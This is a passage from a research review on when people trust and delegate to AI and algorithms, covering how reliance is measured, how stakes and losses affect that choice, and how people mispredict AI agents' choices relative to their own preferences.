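Luck could therefore account for as much as 84% of the variation between participants. At that extreme, the consistency of the behaviour measure would be about 0.16, and correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.6. The real correlation is probably lower, since luck produces less variation when some cases are easy and others are hard. A similar calculation for switching, assuming each person disagreed with the AI about six times, gives a corrected correlation of roughly 0.4.

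Agreement and switching had a correlation of 0.70, but they partly count the same decisions, because anyone who switches to the AI's answer also ends up agreeing with it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that both measure reliance well. Agreement can also be high without any reliance, if a person's own judgement happens to match the AI's.

#### Self-confidence

Someone who trusts an AI may still have no reason to delegate if she trusts herself more. In the experiment with paid delegation, participants who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. If one participant had a 50% chance of delegating, another with the same belief about the AI but 30 points more self-confidence would have about a 39% chance.

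A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose people rely on an AI in exact proportion to their trust in it minus their confidence in themselves. If the two are unrelated and vary equally between people, then

correlation between trust and reliance = 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

Self-confidence would therefore lower a perfect correlation only to 0.71, still far above the correlations in the studies. For self-confidence to lower it to 0.35 without measurement error, trust and self-confidence would need a correlation of about 0.75, meaning that most people who trusted the AI also trusted themselves.

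But self-confidence and measurement error together could account for most of the gap. If the consistency of the behaviour measure were 0.16, as in the extreme case above, the correlation of 0.71 would fall to 0.71 × √0.16, or about 0.28. So trust could substantially influence what people do even when a short experiment finds a low correlation. However, a low correlation does mean that a trust score alone is a poor way to predict one person's next decision.

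The paid experiment gives less support to the idea that self-confidence hides a strong link between beliefs and delegation. Controlling for confidence made beliefs only slightly better predictors of delegation, raising their coefficient from about 1.8 to 1.9. Other motives, such as the wish to keep control, must also matter.

#### Does asking about trust change behaviour?

People who have just said they trust an AI might follow it more to seem consistent, which psychologists call a question-behaviour effect. Schrills and colleagues tested for this by varying the length of a trust questionnaire and whether participants completed it before the first or second set of decisions. Neither affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

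With about 75 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. Even so, a wish to seem consistent cannot explain why the link between trust and reliance is weak, because it would strengthen that link. The questionnaires in the health and student-support studies also could not have influenced the decisions, because participants answered them afterwards.

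### Attitudes and behaviour in the wider literature

The two large meta-analyses also let us compare attitudes with behaviour. In the results posted for *Not all AI is created equal*, the 67 effects that measured behaviour averaged −0.14 and the rest averaged −0.23, where negative values favour the human. The difference could easily be due to chance. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people's preference for AI in the situations that favour it was stronger in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

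In both results, behaviour was closer to neutral than stated attitudes were, although it was slightly more favourable to AI in one and less favourable in the other. This pattern would fit Patton and Wickens's finding that people's ratings respond more strongly than their actions, but the evidence from the first meta-analysis is too weak to confirm it.

*Descriptive Statistics* also separates responses into feelings, judgements (such as how competent the AI seems) and behaviour, which it defines more broadly, covering 131 effects. In studies from before 2020, people were less favourable to AI than to humans on all three. In later studies, judgements averaged 0.02, which is practically neutral, while feelings averaged −0.17 and behaviour −0.19. People may now consider AI as competent as a human and still be slightly less willing to use it. But different studies measured different responses,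 so some of the gap may come from differences in their tasks.

Neither meta-analysis can show whether people who trust AI more also delegate to it more, because an average measures how a group responded to AI compared with humans. A group could be neutral on average in both attitudes and behaviour even if the people who trusted AI most were the least likely to use it.

Surveys about AI agents have the opposite limitation, because they compare individuals but don't measure behaviour. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine tasks from a set of 45, such as booking travel or getting help with emotional distress. People who trusted an agent more with a task wanted it to do more of that task, as did those who had already used AI for it or expected to save money. Concerns about privacy made no clear difference after the researchers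 accounted for the other answers.

Respondents reported both their trust and their willingness to delegate in the same survey, and their answers had no consequences for them. People who tend to give positive answers will score high on both, which makes the link between trust and delegation look stronger than it would if respondents had to give an agent access to their bank accounts. The survey is better evidence about which tasks people feel comfortable handing over. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones.

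Language models can also give ratings that don't match their choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms for 27 tasks. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and told them to bet an imaginary $100 on one of the two. The expert and the algorithm were the better forecaster equally often, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and as much as 70% of the time in one. These main results come from models available in mid-2024. The models saw track records before betting but not before giving their ratings, which may explain part of the difference between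 the two.

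## Do people delegate more or less when errors cost more?

Research on algorithms often uses "high stakes" to mean any of three things. A mistake may cost the participant more of her own money. It may do more harm to other people, who are usually fictional characters in a scenario she has read. Or it may take away money she already has, instead of only stopping her from winning more. We can learn little about one of these from evidence about the others.

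### Higher stakes don't change which choice is better

Several experiments use the same simple choice. An expert succeeds 60% of the time, an algorithm succeeds 70% of the time, and the participant wins a prize if the one she picks succeeds. Let u(prize) and u(nothing) stand for how much she values winning and not winning. Then

advantage of the algorithm = [0.7 × u(prize) + 0.3 × u(nothing)] − [0.6 × u(prize) + 0.4 × u(nothing)] = 0.1 × [u(prize) − u(nothing)]

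This is positive for anyone who would rather win than not, whatever the prize and however much she dislikes risk. The expert doesn't offer the safety for which cautious people often accept a lower average return. Both choices yield either the prize or nothing, and the expert's yields the prize less often.

On average, refusing the algorithm costs a tenth of the prize, which is 10 cents when the prize is €1 and €1 when it is €10. Suppose someone would pay up to 20 cents to avoid an algorithm. She will pick the expert when the prize is €1, but the algorithm when it is €4, because avoiding it would then cost her 40 cents. If the amount people would pay to avoid the algorithm is fixed, larger prizes should make them use it more. If that amount grows in proportion to the prize, the size of the prize should make no difference. People would use the algorithm less only if the amount grew faster than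 the prize.

Similar reasoning applies to harm and losses. Someone who cares whether a company survives has more reason to choose the adviser who is less likely to ruin it. People typically weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains of the same size, according to a meta-analysis of 607 estimates that Bizer and Filiz cite. Reducing the risk of losing €3 should therefore appeal to them about twice as much as an equal increase in the chance of winning €3. In theory, then, higher stakes of every kind give people more reason to choose the algorithm.

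### Harm to other people

People seem to delegate less to algorithms when errors would do more harm to someone else. For *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues ran an experiment in November 2020 with 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany, who were asked to imagine running a business. Each student read about one of six services and chose whether human experts or a specialised algorithm should provide it, knowing that the experts succeeded 60% of the time and the algorithm 70%. Students then earned €4 if they drew a winning card from a pack of ten, which held seven winning cards if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the experts.

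Before choosing, the students rated how serious the situation was from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matchmaking | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

For the three services where errors would be most serious, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% for the other three (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people avoided the algorithm, the better option, most often where failure would do the most damage.

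But the services differ in much more than seriousness. Students may have doubted that a self-driving car succeeds more often than a human driver but readily believed the same claim about weather forecasts. Scans and criminal cases also raise moral questions that recipes don't.

Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by comparing all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Dividing them by seriousness produced the largest difference. The next largest (p = 0.056) came from separating the services in which the researchers considered algorithms well established (scans, matchmaking and weather) from the rest. These two divisions differ on only two of the six services, so it is hard to tell from the data which one better explains the results.

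They also found that each extra point of rated seriousness lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points, and they argue that this holds regardless of the service. However, the ratings depended heavily on which service a student had read about. A student who rated MRI scans a 10 and chose the doctors could have been reacting to something about MRI scans other than their seriousness.

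In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only its described consequences. In April and May 2024, 150 Ostfalia students imagined being managers at a large company facing a complex decision. They had to choose whether to base it on the advice of a respected management consultant, who was right in 60 of 100 such cases, or a specialised computer program, which was right in 70. Half the students read that the outcome would barely affect the company's sales and profit. The other half read that success would improve them significantly, while failure would damage them dramatically and could even put the company out of business.

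Students chose the consultant 17.3% of the time when the consequences were minor and 30.7% of the time when they were serious (p = 0.056). The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 27, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

Students in both conditions earned €1 if the advice succeeded and nothing if it failed. Choosing the consultant therefore cost them the same 10 cents on average whether or not the company was in danger. The experiment tested how people respond to a description of serious harm, but not how they respond when they have more to lose themselves.

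Filiz and colleagues put more weight on the 99 business students, who might find the scenario more familiar. Among them, the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% when the consequences were slight to 36.2% when they were grave (p = 0.008). Among the other 51 students, it fell slightly, from seven of 23 to six of 28. The theory doesn't predict that only business students would respond to a company's collapse, so the stronger result may be partly due to how the sample happened to divide.

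If the effect is real, it may come from doubts about the success rates. A student might accept that the program does better in general but expect an experienced consultant to take extra care when a company's survival is at stake. She might also find a bad outcome easier to defend if she had followed a respected expert, although the evidence that people choose delegates to avoid blame is mixed.

Other research only partly supports the idea that people delegate less when errors are more serious. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, aversion to algorithms was stronger than average in transport and legal decisions but not in healthcare. Filiz and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which people read about algorithms that had wrongly denied someone a job or a loan. The seriousness of the error did not affect participants' reactions, though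 their pay did not depend on their answers.

Describing more serious harm to others therefore probably leads some people to choose a human expert over an algorithm, but the best-controlled test is small and its result is borderline. The test also didn't let students keep the decision for themselves. Someone who really ran the company might trust neither adviser because of the danger.

### Losses instead of gains

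Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, ran several studies of delegation that framed the same final earnings as either gains or losses. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred a human assistant to an AI, even when the AI had outperformed the human. When they started with a sum of money and lost some of it for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The pattern held across tasks of different complexity and incentives of different sizes.

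Bizer and Filiz expected something similar but found the opposite. In their 2024 experiment, 200 Ostfalia students first did the tedious task of converting 50 letter combinations into numbers. They then chose either a capital-market expert or a robo-adviser to make an investment for them.

| | Threat of loss | Chance of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earned from the first task | €5 | €2 |
| Result of the investment | Lose €3 if it fails | Win €3 if it succeeds |
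| Information about the expert | 40% chance of failure | 60% chance of success |
| Information about the robo-adviser | 30% chance of failure | 70% chance of success |
| Final earnings | €2 or €5 | €2 or €5 |
| Chose the expert | 23% | 9% |

Students in both groups earned an average of €4.10 with the robo-adviser, compared with €3.80 with the expert. Yet significantly more students chose the expert when they faced a loss (p = 0.007). Bizer and Filiz suggest that a loss feels more serious than a missed gain, which would make their result consistent with the experiments on described harm. But this experiment ran in the same laboratory and over the same two weeks as the one about the company. Some students may have taken part in both, so the two results support each other less than results from separate groups would.

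The two groups also differed in more than the threat of a loss. Students in the loss group received a €5 note before they chose, while those in the gain group only saw their €2 on a screen. The loss group earned 10 cents per combination, and the gain group earned 4. The instructions for the loss group mentioned only failure. That could have reminded students that the robo-adviser makes mistakes, although its advantage also looks larger when failure rates of 30% and 40% are compared than when success rates of 70% and 60% are.

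#### Why might the two experiments disagree?

The results most plausibly differ because participants learned in different ways that the algorithm was better. Bockstedt and Buckman report evidence that losses made participants more aware of their situation, and that this awareness weakened their preference for humans. Extra attention can help someone who has overlooked or ignored how well an AI performs. It could do little for the Ostfalia students, who were shown the exact odds and had to answer a control question about the robo-adviser's odds.

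The two experiments also differed greatly in what participants preferred when they stood to gain. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly favoured the human, so there was plenty of room for that preference to weaken. At Ostfalia, 91% of students in the gain group chose the algorithm, so there was almost no aversion to it for losses to reduce. In both experiments, facing a loss moved people towards treating the human and the algorithm equally. Losses might make people less sure of whichever option they would otherwise favour.

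The human alternatives also differed. The Ostfalia students could turn to a "capital market expert", and Hou and Jung's experiments suggest that people give much more weight to a human with such a title. If people want an expert most when they are worried, the threat of a loss would draw more people to an expert than to an ordinary assistant. No experiment has varied these features together with gains and losses, so each explanation remains a guess.

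Other evidence leans towards Bockstedt and Buckman. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) reports three studies in which people preferred to delegate to an AI rather than a human, especially when the decision could lead to losses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who offered only algorithms, found almost identical delegation rates for gains and losses. In a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues that Bizer and Filiz discuss, whether people faced gains or losses affected their trust in a human's recommendation but not in a computer's.

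So far, a threatened loss has shown no dependable effect on whether people choose a human or an algorithm, so a company cannot count on making its software more attractive by describing it as protection against losses. Losses may mainly make people warier of other humans, because losing money through another person's mistake may feel worse than losing it through a program's. That could explain why the preference for humans disappeared in Bockstedt and Buckman's studies, even if no one became keener on the AI. But it would also predict that fewer students at Ostfalia would choose the expert, and more did.

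### The participant's own money

Experiments that vary how much participants can earn come closest to testing the theory. If people had a fixed dislike of algorithms, larger incentives should have weakened the preference for human help in Bockstedt and Buckman's experiments. They report that their pattern held at different incentive sizes, which counts against a fixed dislike, at least for the amounts they used. The 2021 replication of Dietvorst and colleagues' airline experiment likewise found no significant difference between paying people for accuracy and paying everyone $2.

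The three Ostfalia experiments used the same success rates with different prizes, but their scenarios also differed too much to show how the prize affected students' choices. The share of students who chose the expert was 24% when doing so cost them an average of 10 cents, 16% when it cost 30 cents and 39% when it cost 40 cents. In 2024, Filiz and colleagues kept the prize at €1 because each student saw only one version and could not have noticed a difference in pay. Varying the prize would still have been worth testing, because a student who could win €10 would have more to lose by refusing the program than one who could win €1, even if neither knew about the other.

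#### Paying for accuracy

More experiments have studied how payment affects advice-taking. For *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with an algorithm's help. People relied on the algorithm more when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed, whether they were paid for their own results or competed in a tournament. Experiments from 1986 and 1990 had found the reverse. Greiner and colleagues explain that performance pay in those studies seemed to encourage people to put in unproductive effort of their own instead of relying on the algorithm.

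Payment had the opposite effect when the advice was bad. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could ask an AI for advice. The researchers chose obscure details so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. In two of the experiments, with 812 and 843 participants, some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while the others had no money at stake.

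| | Study 2: no stakes | Study 2: 10 cents | Study 3: no stakes | Study 3: 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.44 | 4.93 | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Correct, with AI available | 10% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer, with AI available | 1% | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, without AI | 17% | 21% | 32% | 41% |

People who stood to lose money asked for less advice and got more answers right. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and payment still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. So people must have become less willing to follow the advice, as well as less likely to request it.

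People still followed the AI far too often. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, people with both AI and money at stake were right 17% of the time, wrong 81% of the time and declined 2% of the time. They lost about 6 cents a question on average, and would have lost nothing by declining.

Money may make people care more about being right, so they rely more on an algorithm they believe is better than they are and less on one they doubt. This would explain why payment raised reliance in one experiment and lowered it in the other, but not the results from 1986 and 1990. It would also mean that a fall in reliance when stakes rise isn't necessarily a sign of algorithm aversion.

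Paying people more for a correct answer is different from paying them to work without the algorithm. Under the targeted bonus in Holstein and colleagues' image experiment, participants accepted the AI's label for 10% of the images that carried a bonus and 45% of those that did not. A few pence can evidently change whether people delegate when the payment depends directly on who makes the decision. Some of the gap would have appeared without the bonus, because the bonus applied to images on which the AI's confidence was low.

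#### Raising the amount at risk

Two experiments on advice-taking compared smaller and larger stakes. In the first, *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 85 online workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw a prediction from a text classifier that was wrong about half the time on these reviews, and answered again. Some received fixed pay. The others read that each error would take 80 cents from a $2 bonus on eight of the reviews and 10 cents from a $1 bonus on the other eight.

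On the high-stakes reviews, workers were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the classifier's answer when it was right (p = 0.008), and no less likely to resist it when it was wrong. On the low-stakes reviews, they were worse at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.013). Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure to perform makes people use AI advice more appropriately.

But the effects were tiny. The reported effect size of 0.023 for switching to good advice means that a randomly chosen high-stakes result would be higher than a randomly chosen fixed-pay one about 51% of the time, counting ties as half. Accuracy was 48–49% under every payment scheme, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, with 76 workers, the classifier's predictions came with highlighted words to explain them, and higher stakes no longer produced a significant improvement.

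The high stakes were also lower than they looked. Three errors used up the $2 bonus, after which further errors cost nothing. For someone who guessed on all eight reviews, getting any one of them wrong would reduce the expected bonus by only about 12 cents, compared with 10 cents in the low-stakes set. Workers may not have realised this and may have responded to the warning about 80 cents. If so, the experiment measured the effect of a warning more than the effect of the money, especially as everyone received the same $5 supplement in the end.

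*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), which is unrelated to the other study with that main title, found that higher stakes made people more likely to follow bad advice. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with help from a neural network that was right in 28 of the 40 cases. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening.

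People in the high-stakes group spent longer on their diagnoses but were no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were more likely than the low-stakes group to give a wrong diagnosis, which Johnson interprets as over-reliance. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.054).

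The experiment can't show whether the money or the story caused this, because Johnson changed both together. The high-stakes group also needed 90% accuracy for the full bonus, compared with 75% in the low-stakes group. Below those levels the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 60% in the low-stakes group and 75% in the high-stakes one. Someone who copied the AI every time would have been 70% accurate and earned about £1 under the low-stakes rules but nothing under the high-stakes ones. Participants in the high-stakes group therefore had more reason to question the AI, but they followed its mistakes more often. Johnson suggests that they found the pictures hard to judge and deferred to the AI under pressure. Everyone received £4.50 in the end, so here too the larger sum was promised but not actually at stake.

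Paying for accuracy can make people rely on advice more or less, and the direction seems to depend on the task and the quality of the advice. There is only weak evidence that paying more changes their reliance further, and the evidence on delegation suggests little effect. The amounts were small enough that many participants may have reasonably ignored the difference. A much stronger test would offer the expert who is right 60% of the time and the algorithm that is right 70% of the time, with prizes of €1 and €100. Refusing the algorithm would then cost participants 10 cents on average with the smaller prize and €10 with the larger one.

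## Do people notice when an algorithm's choices differ from their own preferences?

Algorithms that read scans or forecast sales can be judged by how often they are right, but many decisions have no correct answer. How much to give to charity, or whether to accept a risky bet, depends on what a person wants, so even a very capable algorithm may choose something that person would have rejected. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she wanted to avoid but didn't think to rule out. She has to foresee that the agent's choice may differ from her own preferences in order to delegate sensibly.

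### Predicting what an AI would choose

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people can foresee when an algorithm's choices will differ from their own preferences. In January 2025, 300 Americans recruited online made nine decisions involving real money, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They placed bets, chose between earlier and later payments, divided money with strangers and played two strategic games.

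Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, when asked to decide for a busy human user. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. Participants didn't know that the chatbot was GPT-4o. It had no information about them, so it made the same choices for everyone.

| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
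|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days worth taking over 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the stranger | 29 | 33 | 64 |
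| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the stranger | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. They measure it with a number r, the share of the distance from the average human choice to the AI's choice that the predictions covered. An r of 1 would mean that people predicted the AI perfectly on average, and an r of 0 that they expected it to choose like the average person. For the gift from 100 tokens,

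r = (31.7 − 27.3) / (48.9 − 27.3) ≈ 0.20

That was the highest value for any problem, and the lowest was 0.08.

Even these low values may be too high. In the bet with a 35% chance of winning, people expected the AI to bet slightly more than they did themselves, but it bet far less. The formula for r ignores the direction of the error, so it gives 0.15 for a prediction in the wrong direction. The value for gifts may also be too high. In a follow-up experiment in September 2025, 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants and overestimated the average gift from 100 tokens by 3.8 tokens. The predictions for the AI exceeded the average human gift by 4.4 tokens, so people may overestimate gifts in general and have foreseen almost none of the AI's extra generosity.

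Some participants may also have guessed near the middle of the scale because they didn't know what to answer. That could explain the average of 49 in the guessing game, but not the gift predictions, which were far below the middle.

People also expected the AI to share their personal tastes, a tendency He and colleagues call self-projection. When dividing 100 tokens, someone who gave 10 more than another participant predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. The ratio of these differences, written ρ, was about 0.35 in this case and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the nine problems. It should have been zero, because the AI's choice didn't depend on who was predicting it.

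Participants might have been repeating their own remembered answers when they predicted the AI's. To test this, He and colleagues asked them to predict how much the AI would give away out of 200 tokens, a choice they had never made themselves. Participants who had been generous in the other gift problems again predicted a more generous AI, while participants' bets were much less closely related to these predictions. People seem to project a general trait such as generosity onto the AI, not just a remembered number.

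People who used AI at least two days a week did not project their own preferences onto it significantly less than people who used it less often, and their predictions were no more accurate. Projection was about as strong when people predicted each other's choices. Penn Today reports He's suggestion that the marketing and design of AI products may add to people's misperceptions, but the experiment did not test causes.

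The values of r describe only how GPT-4o, now several generations old, behaved on these problems. Predictions tended to be closer to the choices of two smaller models than to GPT-4o's. Self-projection is more likely to last, as He and colleagues argue, because it can arise whenever people with different preferences predict the same AI's choice.

### From wrong predictions to bad delegation

Nobody in this experiment delegated anything. He and colleagues instead used a mathematical model to work out how such mistaken beliefs would affect delegation. In a simplified version, a person has to choose a number, such as how much to donate, and four quantities matter:

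- b is how far the AI's choice lies above the average person's ideal choice
- θ is how far this person's own ideal choice lies above that average
- r is the share of the AI's bias b that she foresees
- ρ is the share of her own difference θ that she wrongly expects the AI to reproduce

The AI's choice misses her ideal by b − θ. The model assumes that the harm grows with the square of the miss, so missing by twice as much is four times as bad:

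true loss = (b − θ)²

perceived loss = (rb − (1 − ρ)θ)²

The two are equal for someone with correct beliefs, whose r is 1 and whose ρ is 0. Now take a person whose ideal is 1 below average, so θ = −1, and an AI that chooses 2 above average, so b = 2. If r and ρ are both 0.5, then

- true loss = (2 + 1)² = 9
- perceived loss = (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1)² = 1.5² = 2.25

If she doesn't delegate, she can study the problem, which takes effort, or choose without studying it and risk a mistake. If the better of these options gives her a loss of 4, she will delegate, because she perceives the loss from delegating as only 2.25. Her actual loss will be 9. With values closer to those in the experiment, such as r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, her perceived loss would be only 0.81.

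He and colleagues concentrate on people who delegate too much, but the same errors can make someone delegate too little. Their results for the gift from 100 tokens imply these average predictions:

| Person's own gift | Gift she expects from the AI | Gap she expects | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 22 | 49 |
| 27 | 32 | 4 | 22 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 1 |

People who give nothing and people who give an average amount both greatly underestimate how much the AI's choices will differ from their own preferences. People with the unusual preference for an equal split would get almost exactly what they want from GPT-4o, but they don't expect to, because they assume its choices are closer to the average person's. As a result, they may keep the decision needlessly.

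The model also treats people as certain of their predictions, and the experiment asked only for a best guess. Someone who knows that she might be wrong should count that as a further cost:

perceived loss = (rb − (1 − ρ)θ)² + variance of her uncertainty about the AI's choice

If the person with a perceived loss of 2.25 has a standard deviation of 1.5 around her prediction, the variance adds 2.25, for a total of 4.5. That is above 4, so she keeps the decision after all. Someone who knows little about an AI trained on human writing may reasonably use her own choice as a clue to what it will do. The danger is greatest when people are confident in these predictions, and He and colleagues did not measure confidence in individual predictions.

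### How a better-aligned AI can leave people worse off

The model implies that reducing an AI's bias can harm the people who use it. Suppose someone with average preferences (θ = 0) foresees half of the AI's bias (r = 0.5) and would lose 4 without the AI.

| AI's bias | Loss she expects from delegating | What she does | Loss she suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4.41 | Decides herself | 4 |
| 3.8 | 3.61 | Delegates | 14.44 |
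| 3 | 2.25 | Delegates | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | Delegates | 4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | Delegates | 1 |

When the AI's bias is 4.2, it looks bad enough to her that she avoids it. When the bias falls to 3.8, the AI looks just good enough to use, but it is still much worse than deciding alone, and her loss more than triples. She gains from having the AI only once its bias falls below 2. The earlier improvements could not hurt a person with correct beliefs, who would not delegate until then. They also could not hurt someone who delegated equally often regardless of the AI's bias, because the harm comes entirely from delegating more as the AI improves.

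Self-projection can have a similar effect on people with unusual tastes. Suppose the AI makes the ideal choice for the average person, but users wrongly expect a choice halfway between that and their own ideal. Their loss is the square of the distance between the choice and their ideal, while deciding alone means a loss of 4. Someone whose ideal is 3.8 away from the average expects to lose 3.61 by delegating, so she delegates and loses 14.44. Someone whose ideal is 4.2 away expects to lose 4.41, so she decides for herself and loses only 4. The person with the more unusual taste ends up better off because she can tell that the AI doesn't suit her.

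These results are theoretical, and no experiment has shown an improved AI harming people in this way. The model also covers only a single decision. Someone who delegates repeatedly might notice that the results are not what she wanted and stop delegating.

### Telling an AI what you want

GPT-4o had no information about the people in He and colleagues' experiment, but real users can describe what they want or give an agent access to their past choices. Ellis and Huang compared these two methods between February and April 2026. Their analysis covers 267 Americans, who earned an average of $12 each.

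Participants made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier choices on the screen. For each participant, the researchers set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, one given the participant's instructions and the other given the participant's 13 choices. Finally, participants made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' choices. The bonus came from one randomly drawn lottery, which could be one that an agent had chosen, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

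| Information used to predict the new choices | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Participant's 13 past choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

An agent with no information about a participant matched 65% of her choices, so most of the agreement came from preferences that people share. Both personalised agents matched at least 95% of choices on easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, but only 66–70% on the other questions. Some of the remaining mismatches may reflect people's own inconsistency, which no agent could predict.

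Past choices had a small but statistically significant three-point advantage over instructions. This seems to be because people have difficulty putting their preferences into words, since the advantage almost disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. Two past choices could be as informative as the average participant's instructions if the choices came from the harder questions.

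Written instructions worked especially poorly for people whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but reverse that preference when both prizes become proportionally less likely. Each additional violation of this kind was associated with a match rate 4.1 percentage points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for past choices. Such preferences are probably harder to explain, but they still show up in people's choices.

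#### Can people tell which agent suits them?

Before making their new choices, participants also picked one of the two agents to act for them in a set of lotteries that could determine their bonus. The agent given their past choices worked better for 46% of participants, the agent given their instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Excluding these ties, 56% of participants picked the agent that worked better for them, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.133). If all of them had picked the agent given their past choices, 62% would have been right.

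Ellis and Huang conclude that people often fail to recognise which method works better for them. Participants usually chose the agent they later said they had expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two.

However, this test was hard to pass because the two agents disagreed on only about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three out of 13, so a single question could determine which one counted as better. Even a participant who knew which agent would suit her in the long run would often have picked the one that did worse on these 13. With about 195 people left after excluding ties, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 63%, which is consistent with a modest ability to choose well. Participants could not refuse both agents, so the experiment also doesn't show whether they would have delegated at all.

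People can become too confident in an agent they helped create. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped build language-model agents to represent their views on household energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, but an independent assessment found that the match was worse than they thought. The agents were most accurate on questions where people agreed with each other and least accurate where they disagreed, which is where a personal agent is most needed.

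Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their view to match it. This makes misalignment harder to define, because a later check will find that they agree with the agent, although it did not represent their original view. The study suggests several reasons for the overconfidence, including people's fondness for things they have built themselves and their readiness to accept general statements as personal insights.

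### Do people want an algorithm that copies them?

People don't necessarily want an algorithm to follow their past choices, even though those choices may be the better guide to their preferences. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, with a co-author, studied delegation of lottery choices, a task meant to resemble using a robo-adviser. One algorithm always picked the lottery with the highest expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. Another used "modern decision science" to pick what a participant's earlier choices suggested she would want, while avoiding clearly bad options. In a brief project summary with no date or figures, the researchers report that most people were happy to delegate to the expected-value algorithm from the start, and that clearly fewer delegated to the one that inferred their preferences.

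In principle, the preference-inferring algorithm should suit anyone who dislikes risk better than the expected-value algorithm does. Suppose a cautious person would rather have a certain $4 than an even chance of $10 or nothing. The expected-value algorithm will take the gamble for her because its average payout is $5. But she can understand that rule and predict what it will do, whereas she can't easily check what the other algorithm has inferred from her past behaviour. People may therefore choose the expected-value algorithm, even though they can see that it doesn't match their preferences, because they would have to take the other algorithm's match on trust.

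Participants may also not regard the expected-value algorithm as misaligned. Someone who thinks her own choices were muddled may want an algorithm to correct them, and may think that one that imitates her would only repeat her mistakes. Her choices would then be a poor measure of what she wants the algorithm to choose.

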